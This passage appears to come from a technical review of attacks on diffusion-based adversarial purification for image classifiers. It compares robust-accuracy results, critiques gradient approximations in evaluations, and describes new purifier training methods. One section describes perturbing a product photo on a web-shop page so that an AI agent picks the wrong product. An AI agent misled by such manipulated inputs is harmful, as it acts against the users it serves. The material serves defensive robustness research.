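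In this retest, robust accuracy under the plain attack on DiffPure fell from 45.69% with one purification to 42.75% with 50, while under DiffAttack it rose from 55.49% to 61.57%. Averaging strengthens whichever label most purifications support, so many of DiffAttack's images must have fooled the classifier in only a minority of purifications. The plain attack made the wrong label win on average for more images.

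Kassis and colleagues also repeated an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, using 20 attack steps and purifying each final image 20 times. They measured robust accuracies of 30.86% for DiffPure and 10.55% for GDMP, compared with the 56.25% and 40.97% that Liu and colleagues had reported. Kassis and colleagues say that both tests counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 purified copies was misclassified, and they attribute the difference to their corrected gradients.

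### Does the loss make up for poor gradients?

A purifier loss that makes no difference with exact gradients could still help when the gradients are poor. This would explain why DiffAttack looked strong in 2023 and later lost its advantage, but the evidence for it depends on which gradients DiffAttack used.

Kang and colleagues presented checkpointing as a replacement for the adjoint method, but Kassis and colleagues and the MEFA paper both state that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method against DiffPure. The MEFA paper compares its own code with DiffAttack's to show the difference. If they are right, DiffAttack and the earlier attack both used adjoint gradients, so checkpointing can't explain DiffPure's fall from 70.64% to 46.88%. The remaining possible explanations are the purifier loss, the decision to keep optimising mislabelled images, and the small sample.

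The MEFA experiments re-tested several attacks on DiffPure with the same procedure. Together, the results show how robust accuracy changed with the gradient and the loss.

| Gradient | Purifier loss | One purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | No | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| Adjoint | Yes (DiffAttack) | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Surrogate | No | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| Exact | No | 45.69% | 42.75% |

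With adjoint gradients, the attack that included a purifier loss was about 30 points stronger. With better gradients, an attack without the loss was stronger still. We would expect this if the loss compensates for poor gradients. It may do so because numerical errors in the adjoint method can build up as it works back through the purification, so a loss on an early denoising state would get a more accurate gradient than a loss at the end. The loss's direct comparison with the input could also help.

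The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The first row comes from 100 images and the others from 510, and the first row's attack used fixed step sizes while DiffAttack adapted them. The first row's figure is also surprisingly high, since earlier tests with adjoint gradients left DiffPure at 70.64% and 74.38%. Compared with those figures, DiffAttack's advantage in the single-purification test would be 15 to 19 points.

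The table also lacks an attack that combines exact gradients with the purifier loss, so the 10-to-19-point gap between the second and last rows isn't evidence that the loss does harm. The MEFA paper attributes DiffAttack's weaker result to approximate gradients, including on the discrete DDPM purifier, where accuracy after 50 purifications was 67.65% under DiffAttack and 35.29% under the plain attack. One of the paper's arguments is that DiffAttack differentiates a combined loss, but this changes what the attack optimises without making the gradient inexact. The DiffAttack code shown for this purifier also applies the chain rule in the ordinary way. Something other than approximate gradients, possibly the purifier loss, may therefore have caused the difference on this purifier.

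With exact gradients, the purifier loss might make little difference partly because the published code averages the squared distance over all pixel values instead of summing it. On a CIFAR-10 image, this divides the gradient by 3,072. If the input and the purified image differ by 0.1 at a typical colour value, the direct part of the gradient there is only about 0.00007. This term can determine PGD's direction only where the classification gradient is even smaller, so two attacks that differ only by this term could take nearly the same steps on many images. That would fit the identical majority-vote results on DiffPure, provided that Kassis and colleagues kept this averaging.

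The gradients in DiffHammer's experiments were also poor, because the code mismatched the sizes of the denoising steps. Kassis and colleagues quote worst-of-10 robustness from those experiments. For DiffPure, they list 33.79% under DiffAttack and 36.91% under plain PGD, which would make DiffAttack slightly stronger. For GDMP, they list 37.70% under DiffAttack and 31.05% under plain PGD, which would make DiffAttack weaker.

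The two PGD figures seem to be swapped, since Wang and colleagues themselves report 31.05% for DiffPure and 36.91% for GDMP. With their figures, DiffAttack was slightly weaker than plain PGD on both defenses, by about 14 and 4 of 512 images, which is within the range of chance. The purifier loss therefore did not visibly help with these faulty gradients.

Wang and colleagues' results at 4/255 also don't isolate the effect of the purifier loss, because they report DiffAttack and AutoAttack together in one row. That combined row was close to plain PGD on DiffPure and GDMP. On the LM purifier, PGD was stronger, leaving 20.90% worst-of-10 robustness compared with 25.78% for the combined row.

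A purifier loss may therefore help with only some faulty gradients. The adjoint method's errors can grow with the length of the path, which would give early losses an advantage. DiffHammer's mismatch affected the derivative at every step, including the early ones. Fixing the gradient was the better remedy in both cases. Exact gradients now fit in memory, and an approximation that stays close to the real purification can work almost as well. When Lee and Kim attacked a purifier that used random denoising steps, robust accuracy was 46.68% with gradients from a deterministic version and 44.77% with gradients from the matching version.

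### Low-frequency perturbations

The attack that lowered robustness most kept the classification loss but allowed different perturbations. Kassis and colleagues adapted it from UnMarker, a method for removing hidden watermarks from images. The attack changes neighbouring pixels smoothly and limits how different the image may look, with no fixed limit on the change to each colour value.

The visual difference is measured by LPIPS, which compares the features a trained network computes for two images. The attacker solves

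$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\; \ell\big(F(P(x_{\text{adv}})),y\big) + c\,\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x_{\text{adv}})-0.05,\;0\}, \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = K_\theta(x+\delta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is negative when the classifier assigns a wrong label. The second term is zero while the LPIPS distance is below 0.05. Above that limit, it grows quickly because $c$ is between $10^4$ and $10^8$. The attack discards any result that exceeds the limit.

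The attacker can change the image in two ways. The array $\delta$ alters pixels directly, as in an ordinary attack. The filters $K_\theta$ then replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack learns separate weights for each pixel, whereas an ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere. The filters also give less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, which preserves the edges of objects. On CIFAR-10, the attack applies four filters in a row, between 3 and 7 pixels wide, which initially leave the image unchanged. The gradient of the classification loss passes back through the classifier, the purifier and the filters.

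The table compares this attack with plain AutoAttack under majority vote. Each row uses the same number of purifications for both attacks, 128 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet.

| Purifier and classifier | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 47.72% | 3.13% |
| GDMP, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 29.69% | 0.00% |
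| DiffPure, DeiT-S, ImageNet | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S, ImageNet | 32.83% | 0.39% |

The low-frequency attack reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% across all ten combinations of purifier and classifier that Kassis and colleagues tested. Using an adversarially trained classifier didn't help, as its robust accuracy behind DiffPure was 0.78%.

Kassis and colleagues explain that DiffPure's noise easily hides sharp changes to single pixels, while smooth changes survive it. The noise alone can't account for this, because Gaussian noise is equally strong along smooth and sharp patterns. The denoiser treats them differently. Suppose that natural images vary along a smooth pattern with a standard deviation of 3, and along a fine pattern with a standard deviation of 0.1. If everything is Gaussian and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, the best estimate keeps this share of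 a change to the input:

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+0.32^2} \approx 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.32^2} \approx 0.09$$

The denoiser keeps nearly all of the smooth change because natural images often differ in that way, and removes most of the fine-grained change because it looks like noise. A smooth perturbation can therefore reach the classifier in most noise draws, which an attacker needs to win a majority vote.

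The results don't show how much of the drop comes from smoothness, because an LPIPS limit can allow much larger pixel changes than 8/255 and none of the reported tests used the same limit without filters. StAdv, an older attack that slightly shifts pixels instead of recolouring them, also defeated every purifier under majority vote. Kassis and colleagues left it out of their main results because it visibly damaged the ImageNet images, but its success suggests that much of the remaining robustness depends on the maximum-norm limit.

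Their evidence that people won't notice the low-frequency changes is earlier work that used the same LPIPS threshold, and some sample images. They didn't ask people to judge the new images. The results therefore apply to a different threat from the usual 8/255 or 4/255 test and shouldn't be ranked alongside results from that test. They do show that a classification loss with good gradients can defeat these purifiers almost completely without a separate loss on the purifier.

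### A recent evaluation without a purifier loss

The evaluation in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), an example of current practice, cites DiffAttack for checkpointing but doesn't use its purifier loss. The attacker alters one product photo on a web-shop page to make an AI agent choose the wrong product. The attack is PGD on the cross-entropy of that choice, with exact gradients through every denoising step. It runs for 60 iterations, averages over two noise draws per iteration, and may change each colour value by up to 64/255.

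When attackers didn't know about the defense, the agent's accuracy on 60 pages was 87.5% behind a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer, a purifier that normally adds more noise to the regions the model attends to. The attack lowered it to 57.5%. Behind a simpler purifier with one fixed noise level, the corresponding figures were 85.0% and 50.8%.

To check whether the attack could have done better, the evaluation extended it from 60 to 180 iterations on 20 pages and added a second attack from AutoAttack. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% for Divide-and-Conquer and from 95.0% to 80.0% for the simpler purifier. Sixty iterations were therefore not enough, at least for the simpler purifier, and its 50.8% is probably too high.

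Another check varied the perturbation budget on ten pages. A larger budget should strengthen an attack, so accuracy that stays high as the budget grows can be a sign of misleading gradients. Accuracy hardly changed between 8/255 and 24/255, then fell to 30% and 35% at 128/255. With so few pages, this check rules out only a severe problem with the gradients. Increasing the noise draws from two to eight made little difference.

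These checks can reveal that an attack stopped too early, but not which loss would have done better. The evaluation didn't test whether a purifier loss would have reached the 180-iteration result sooner, which is possible even with exact gradients.

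## Changing the purifier to resist these attacks

If attacks succeed mainly by exploiting the purifier, a better purifier should raise robust accuracy without any change to the classifier. Researchers have tried retraining the denoising network, guiding it with a second classifier and replacing the usual denoising run with a different procedure. They report gains for all of these, but the reliability of each gain depends on the attack used to measure it.

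The first test of a defense can be misleading. MimicDiffusion reported robust accuracy of about 92%, but when Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients, its worst-of-128 robustness was 2.73% in one test and 4.3% in another. Part of the drop comes from the strict worst-of-128 count, under which an image that fools the classifier in only 2% of purifications fails 92% of the time. However, robustness was also low under a majority vote.

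No published test of the defenses below included a purifier loss adapted to the new defense or reported worst-of-N robustness. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack that fills these gaps.

### Training the denoiser on adversarial images

DiffPure's network learned only from clean images with added Gaussian noise. In adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), Liu and colleagues continued the training on images that also contain an adversarial perturbation.

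Each training step has two parts, the first of which finds a perturbation. The code adds noise to a training image, computes the denoising network's one-step estimate of the clean image, passes that estimate to an ordinary classifier and follows the gradient that raises the classification loss. It does this five times, and each gradient passes through the denoising network only once.

The second part trains the network to recover the clean image $x_0$ despite the perturbation:

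$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big\lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_0(x'_t)\big\rVert^2\right], \qquad x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon + \lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\Big)$$

To make $\epsilon_\delta$, Liu and colleagues sort a set of Gaussian random numbers and replace each value of the perturbation with the number of the same rank, so that the result resembles the noise the network was trained on. The weight $\lambda_t$ is about 0.09 at step 100. That gives the perturbation a standard deviation of about 0.028, roughly half of what remains of a full 8/255 perturbation after noising.

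The evaluation of ADDT used 1,024 images per dataset and attacked them using PGD with exact gradients and a classification loss. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy before and after the extra training, under a weaker and a stronger version of the attack.

| Purifier | 20 steps, 10 noise draws | 200 steps, 20 noise draws |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 55.96% → 62.11% | 48.93% → 55.76% |
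| Smaller model, random denoising, CIFAR-10 | 47.27% → 51.46% | 41.02% → 46.19% |
| Smaller model, deterministic denoising, CIFAR-10 | 43.16% → 47.85% | 36.23% → 41.11% |
| ImageNet | 46.92% → 48.02% | 35.31% → 35.83% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap grew slightly under a longer attack with more noise draws. We would expect it to narrow if the extra training had only made the gradients harder to use. The retrained purifiers also did better when the attacker knew all the random noise in advance, so the improvement does not depend on randomness alone. On ImageNet, however, the gain under the stronger attack is about five images.

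The Gaussian reshaping lowered robust accuracy under the weaker attack. When Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary maximum-norm perturbations instead, robust accuracy was 52.64% with random denoising and 50.49% with deterministic denoising, compared with 51.46% and 46.48% for ADDT. But the unshaped perturbations damaged the model's ability to generate images. They raised its FID from 3.2 to 13.6, while ADDT raised it to 5.2. The purifier trained on them also did slightly worse against perturbations with limited Euclidean length.

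### A path from noised adversarial images to clean ones

During purification, the perturbation should be present at full strength when denoising begins and gone when it ends. Li and colleagues built this into the training of ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model. If $\delta$ is the perturbation and $T$ the step where denoising begins, the training image at step $t$ is

$$x^d_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon + c_t\,\delta, \qquad c_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{1/\bar\alpha_t-1}{1/\bar\alpha_T-1}$$

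At $t=T$, this is exactly the noised adversarial image, and by $t=0$ the perturbation has disappeared. With $T=100$, about a quarter of it remains at step 50. Li and colleagues derived this schedule by requiring that the formula for a denoising step not contain $\delta$, since the defender doesn't know it. The multiple of $\delta$ removed by step $t$ equals $w_t$, the share of an ordinary purifier's total change that has appeared by that step.

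The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \epsilon + \frac{c_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\delta - \epsilon_\theta(x^d_t,t)\Big\rVert^2$$

This is the ordinary noise-prediction loss when there is no perturbation. Otherwise, the network has to predict the noise and the perturbation together, so subtracting its prediction removes both. As in ADDT, Li and colleagues compute the perturbation from a classification loss on the one-step guess, here with three PGD steps. They hold the time step and the noise fixed within each training step, so the search for the perturbation doesn't need to average over noise draws.

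The ADBM paper proves that if its training loss fell to zero, one denoising step would restore the clean image exactly. On real images the loss can't reach zero, because noise hides details that no network can recover. A second theorem states that ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to return a clean image. Its proof drops the normalising constants of two different distributions and then compares what is left, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

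The experiments are better evidence. Li and colleagues attacked both purifiers three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws. With perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 42.2% for the unmodified purifier and 47.7% for ADBM. Accuracy also rose from 44.3% to 49.6% against perturbations limited by the sum of their absolute values, which the training had not covered. It rose from 39.7% to 47.9% on SVHN, the house-number dataset, at 8/255, and from 22.2% to 25.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 4/255.

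The baseline in these tests is a fast version of DiffPure with five deterministic denoising steps. The standard version, with 100 random steps, scored 45.83% under the same attack, so ADBM's lead over it is only about two points, which could be due to chance. But ADBM is much faster. On one graphics card, purifying and classifying took 0.25 seconds with five steps and 4.4 seconds with 100. Li and colleagues did not report results for ADBM with 100 random steps, which would be the fairer comparison for robustness.

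### Which perturbations make useful training data

Both groups also tried training on perturbations generated with a purifier loss. Liu and colleagues used the squared reconstruction error. Li and colleagues left out the classifier and presumably maximised the bridge loss instead. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which each group measured with its own attack.

| Extra training | ADDT, random denoising | ADDT, deterministic denoising | ADBM |
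|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27% | 43.16% | 42.2% |
| Clean images | 47.27% | 41.41% | Not reported |
| Perturbations that raise the purifier's error | 46.97% | 40.92% | 44.0% |
| Perturbations that raise the classification loss | 51.46% | 47.85% | 47.7% |

Training the purifier on images that damage its reconstruction brought little or no benefit. The perturbations that most increase the purifier's error are evidently not the ones that change the label. This mismatch is also the main weakness of purifier losses in attacks. The comparison somewhat favours the last row, because the test attacks also used a classification loss. A purifier trained on reconstruction errors might do better against an attack that tries to cause them.

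The useful perturbations depend on a classifier, so the purifier might only be learning to cover up that classifier's weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested this by placing an ADBM trained with WideResNet-70-16 in front of other classifiers. Robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 rose from 42.4% to 45.1%, close to the 45.3% from an ADBM trained with that classifier. With a vision transformer, it rose from 25.0% to 28.9%, compared with 30.9% from an ADBM trained with the transformer. Most of the improvement therefore carries over, which supports the idea that the purified images themselves are better, though some of the benefit may come from weaknesses that the classifiers share.

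### Guidance from a robust classifier

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, left the diffusion model as it was and trained a second classifier to guide it. They call the result an adversarially guided diffusion model, or AGDM. The training loss for the guidance classifier $f_\phi$ is

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\phi(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\delta}\, D\big(f_\phi(x),\,f_\phi(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

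where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\lambda$ is 6. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second, the robustness term, penalises the classifier if a small perturbation can change its output.

At each denoising step, AGDM's guidance brings the guidance classifier's class scores for the partly denoised image closer to its scores for the input. It also raises the probability of a chosen label, which has to come from a prediction because a defender doesn't know the correct one. If the guidance classifier is robust, the perturbation should hardly affect the input's class scores, whereas GDMP pulls the image toward the input's pixels, which include the perturbation.

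Reported robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose from 46.84% with DiffPure to 64.06% on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and from 38.71% to 45.90% on ImageNet at 4/255. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.48% to 68.75%.

These results don't fully test whether a stronger purifier is enough, because the purifier contains an adversarially trained classifier. In the same comparison, adversarially trained classifiers of the same size reached 65% to 66% on CIFAR-10 without any purifier. Much of AGDM's gain may therefore come from the robustness of its guidance classifier. Having that classifier label the images by itself would be the obvious control. On ImageNet, however, AGDM beat the listed adversarially trained classifiers, the best of which reached 39.11%, so the combination may add robustness that neither part has alone.

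Lin and colleagues followed Lee and Kim's test procedure, which was designed around the surrogate process. If the attack left out the gradient paths through AGDM's guidance, the 64.06% figure could be far too high, as MimicDiffusion's result was.

### Optimising the image at test time

Some purifiers treat the image as a set of adjustable numbers and improve it by gradient descent, instead of running a denoising process from start to finish. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) propose a purifier of this kind that uses two or three noise levels at once.

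In the two-level version, each iteration adds light noise to one copy of the image and heavier noise to another. The diffusion model denoises each copy in a single step, which gives a fine guess $u_f$ and a coarse guess $u_c$. The purifier then moves the image toward the target

$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

and repeats this 20 times in the main CIFAR-10 tests. Wesego and Rooshenas argue that the coarse guess suppresses the perturbation while the fine guess preserves detail. In the main tests, $\gamma$ is 1.4, so the target is $1.4\,u_f - 0.4\,u_c$ and moves away from the coarse guess. At $\gamma=1$, the coarse guess drops out altogether, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was already 85.93%. At 1.5 it was 87.04%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Combining noise levels therefore adds little in this test. It matters more for perturbations with limited Euclidean length, where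 accuracy rose from 63.40% to 69.33% over the same range, and to 89.05% with an added penalty on disagreement between the guesses.

#### Gradients through an optimisation

Purifiers of this kind are easy to attack incorrectly. If each iteration takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a loss $L_{\text{guide}}$, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L_{\text{guide}}(z_k)$$

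PyTorch discards the second-derivative term by default, leaving only the identity, so the attack becomes BPDA without any warning. Wesego and Rooshenas found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, an earlier purifier that uses the vision-language model CLIP to optimise the image. Restoring the missing term reduced the robust accuracy of two CLIPure versions from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0%.

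TARO's main test also uses an approximate gradient, which simplifies the path through the repeated updates. The table compares this test with two later ones. AAOpt, an earlier defense by Wesego and Rooshenas, adds a model of adversarial perturbations trained on examples of attacks. TARO-2-AA combines TARO with AAOpt.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images | TARO-2 | AAOpt | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
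| PGD, approximate gradient, 8/255 | 512 per trial | 88.27% | 85.12% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack through the full optimisation | 128 | 71.09% | 85.54% | 87.50% |
| Low-frequency attack | 64 per trial | Not reported | 85.41% | 90.10% |

Plain TARO lost 17 points of accuracy in the test that differentiated through the full optimisation. Wesego and Rooshenas had tried to rule out misleading gradients by removing an operation that blocks gradients inside the purifier, and accuracy fell by less than two points. But they still used the approximate attack, so they could not see what the approximation missed.

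Even the full-gradient test may be too weak, because AutoAttack often does badly against random purifiers. When Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure with exact gradients and 20 noise draws, its robust accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. A more informative attack on TARO would combine PGD with gradients through the full optimisation.

#### The low-frequency attack

TARO-2-AA scored 90.10% under the low-frequency attack, which reduced a DiffPure-style purifier to 0% in the same experiment. The TARO-2-AA result comes from three trials of 64 images, with 20 noise draws per gradient and 100 attack steps. Wesego and Rooshenas do not say whether the attack differentiated through the full optimisation.

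They also tested only the combined defense. AAOpt reached 85.41% without TARO, and the difference corresponds to nine of 192 tests, which could be chance. Most of the resistance therefore seems to come from the learned model of perturbations. An attacker could target that model with a new purifier loss, by searching for perturbations that fool the classifier and to which the model assigns low probability. They did not test such an attack.

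The success rule is also more favourable to the defender than in most tests of DiffPure. For the main PGD test, Wesego and Rooshenas used 20 random samples for both the attack and the defense, so the prediction is more like a vote than the result of a single purification. Several of the baselines they compare against come from papers that used other success rules. AGDM's 64.06%, for example, matches the figure Lin and colleagues reported, so AGDM was probably not retested.

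### Stronger noise

A defender can also raise robust accuracy without retraining, by adding more noise. When Li and colleagues increased the noising steps of their five-step DiffPure from 100 to 150, robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, a larger gain than ADBM's, but clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. Liu and colleagues added extra random steps to the denoising, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%.

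Nguyen and colleagues designed NADD, the noise-amplified diffusion defense, to avoid this loss of clean accuracy. It adds much stronger noise than DiffPure does, then uses the input to guide the denoising. They reason that the purified image should lie in a ring around the input, close enough to keep its class but far enough away that the perturbation doesn't return.

Their update is easier to understand after some rearrangement. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, NADD replaces it with

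$$\hat{x}_i = (1-w_i)\,\tilde{x}_i + w_i\,(x_{\text{in}} + u)$$

where $x_{\text{in}}$ is the input and $u$ is a shift in a random direction, with a length between the ring's inner and outer radius. The weight $w_i$ shrinks as the noise decreases and becomes zero before the end.

Each corrected step therefore mixes some of the input, including any perturbation, back into the image. The random shift does little to prevent this, because a 256 by 256 ImageNet picture has 196,608 colour values, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the perturbation. The mixing also replaces some of the added noise with a noise-free copy of the input, so NADD hides the perturbation less well than one would expect from the initial noise level. If the defense works, it is probably because the last denoising steps run without the correction and can still remove the perturbation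 it brought back. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the correction can keep the result near the input with high probability, but when the input is adversarial, the result stays near the adversarial image.

NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so the attack can use exact gradients, which Nguyen and colleagues averaged over 20 noise draws. They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best, and a purification time of about one second per image. Their PGD test on ImageNet ran for only 20 steps. In Liu and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost 12 points when the attack went from 20 steps with ten noise draws to 200 steps with 20.

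The two-point lead is also hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues copied the baselines from earlier papers. The lead implies a previous best of 42.16%, which nearly matches the 42.15% that Lin and colleagues list for Lee and Kim's own purifier under PGD with EOT. If that is the baseline, it and NADD's score come from different attacks and different diffusion models, since NADD uses a newer family called EDM. Before any training against attacks, a DiffPure-style purifier in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests scored 62.50% with an EDM model and somewhat stronger noise, and 47.27% with their smaller model.
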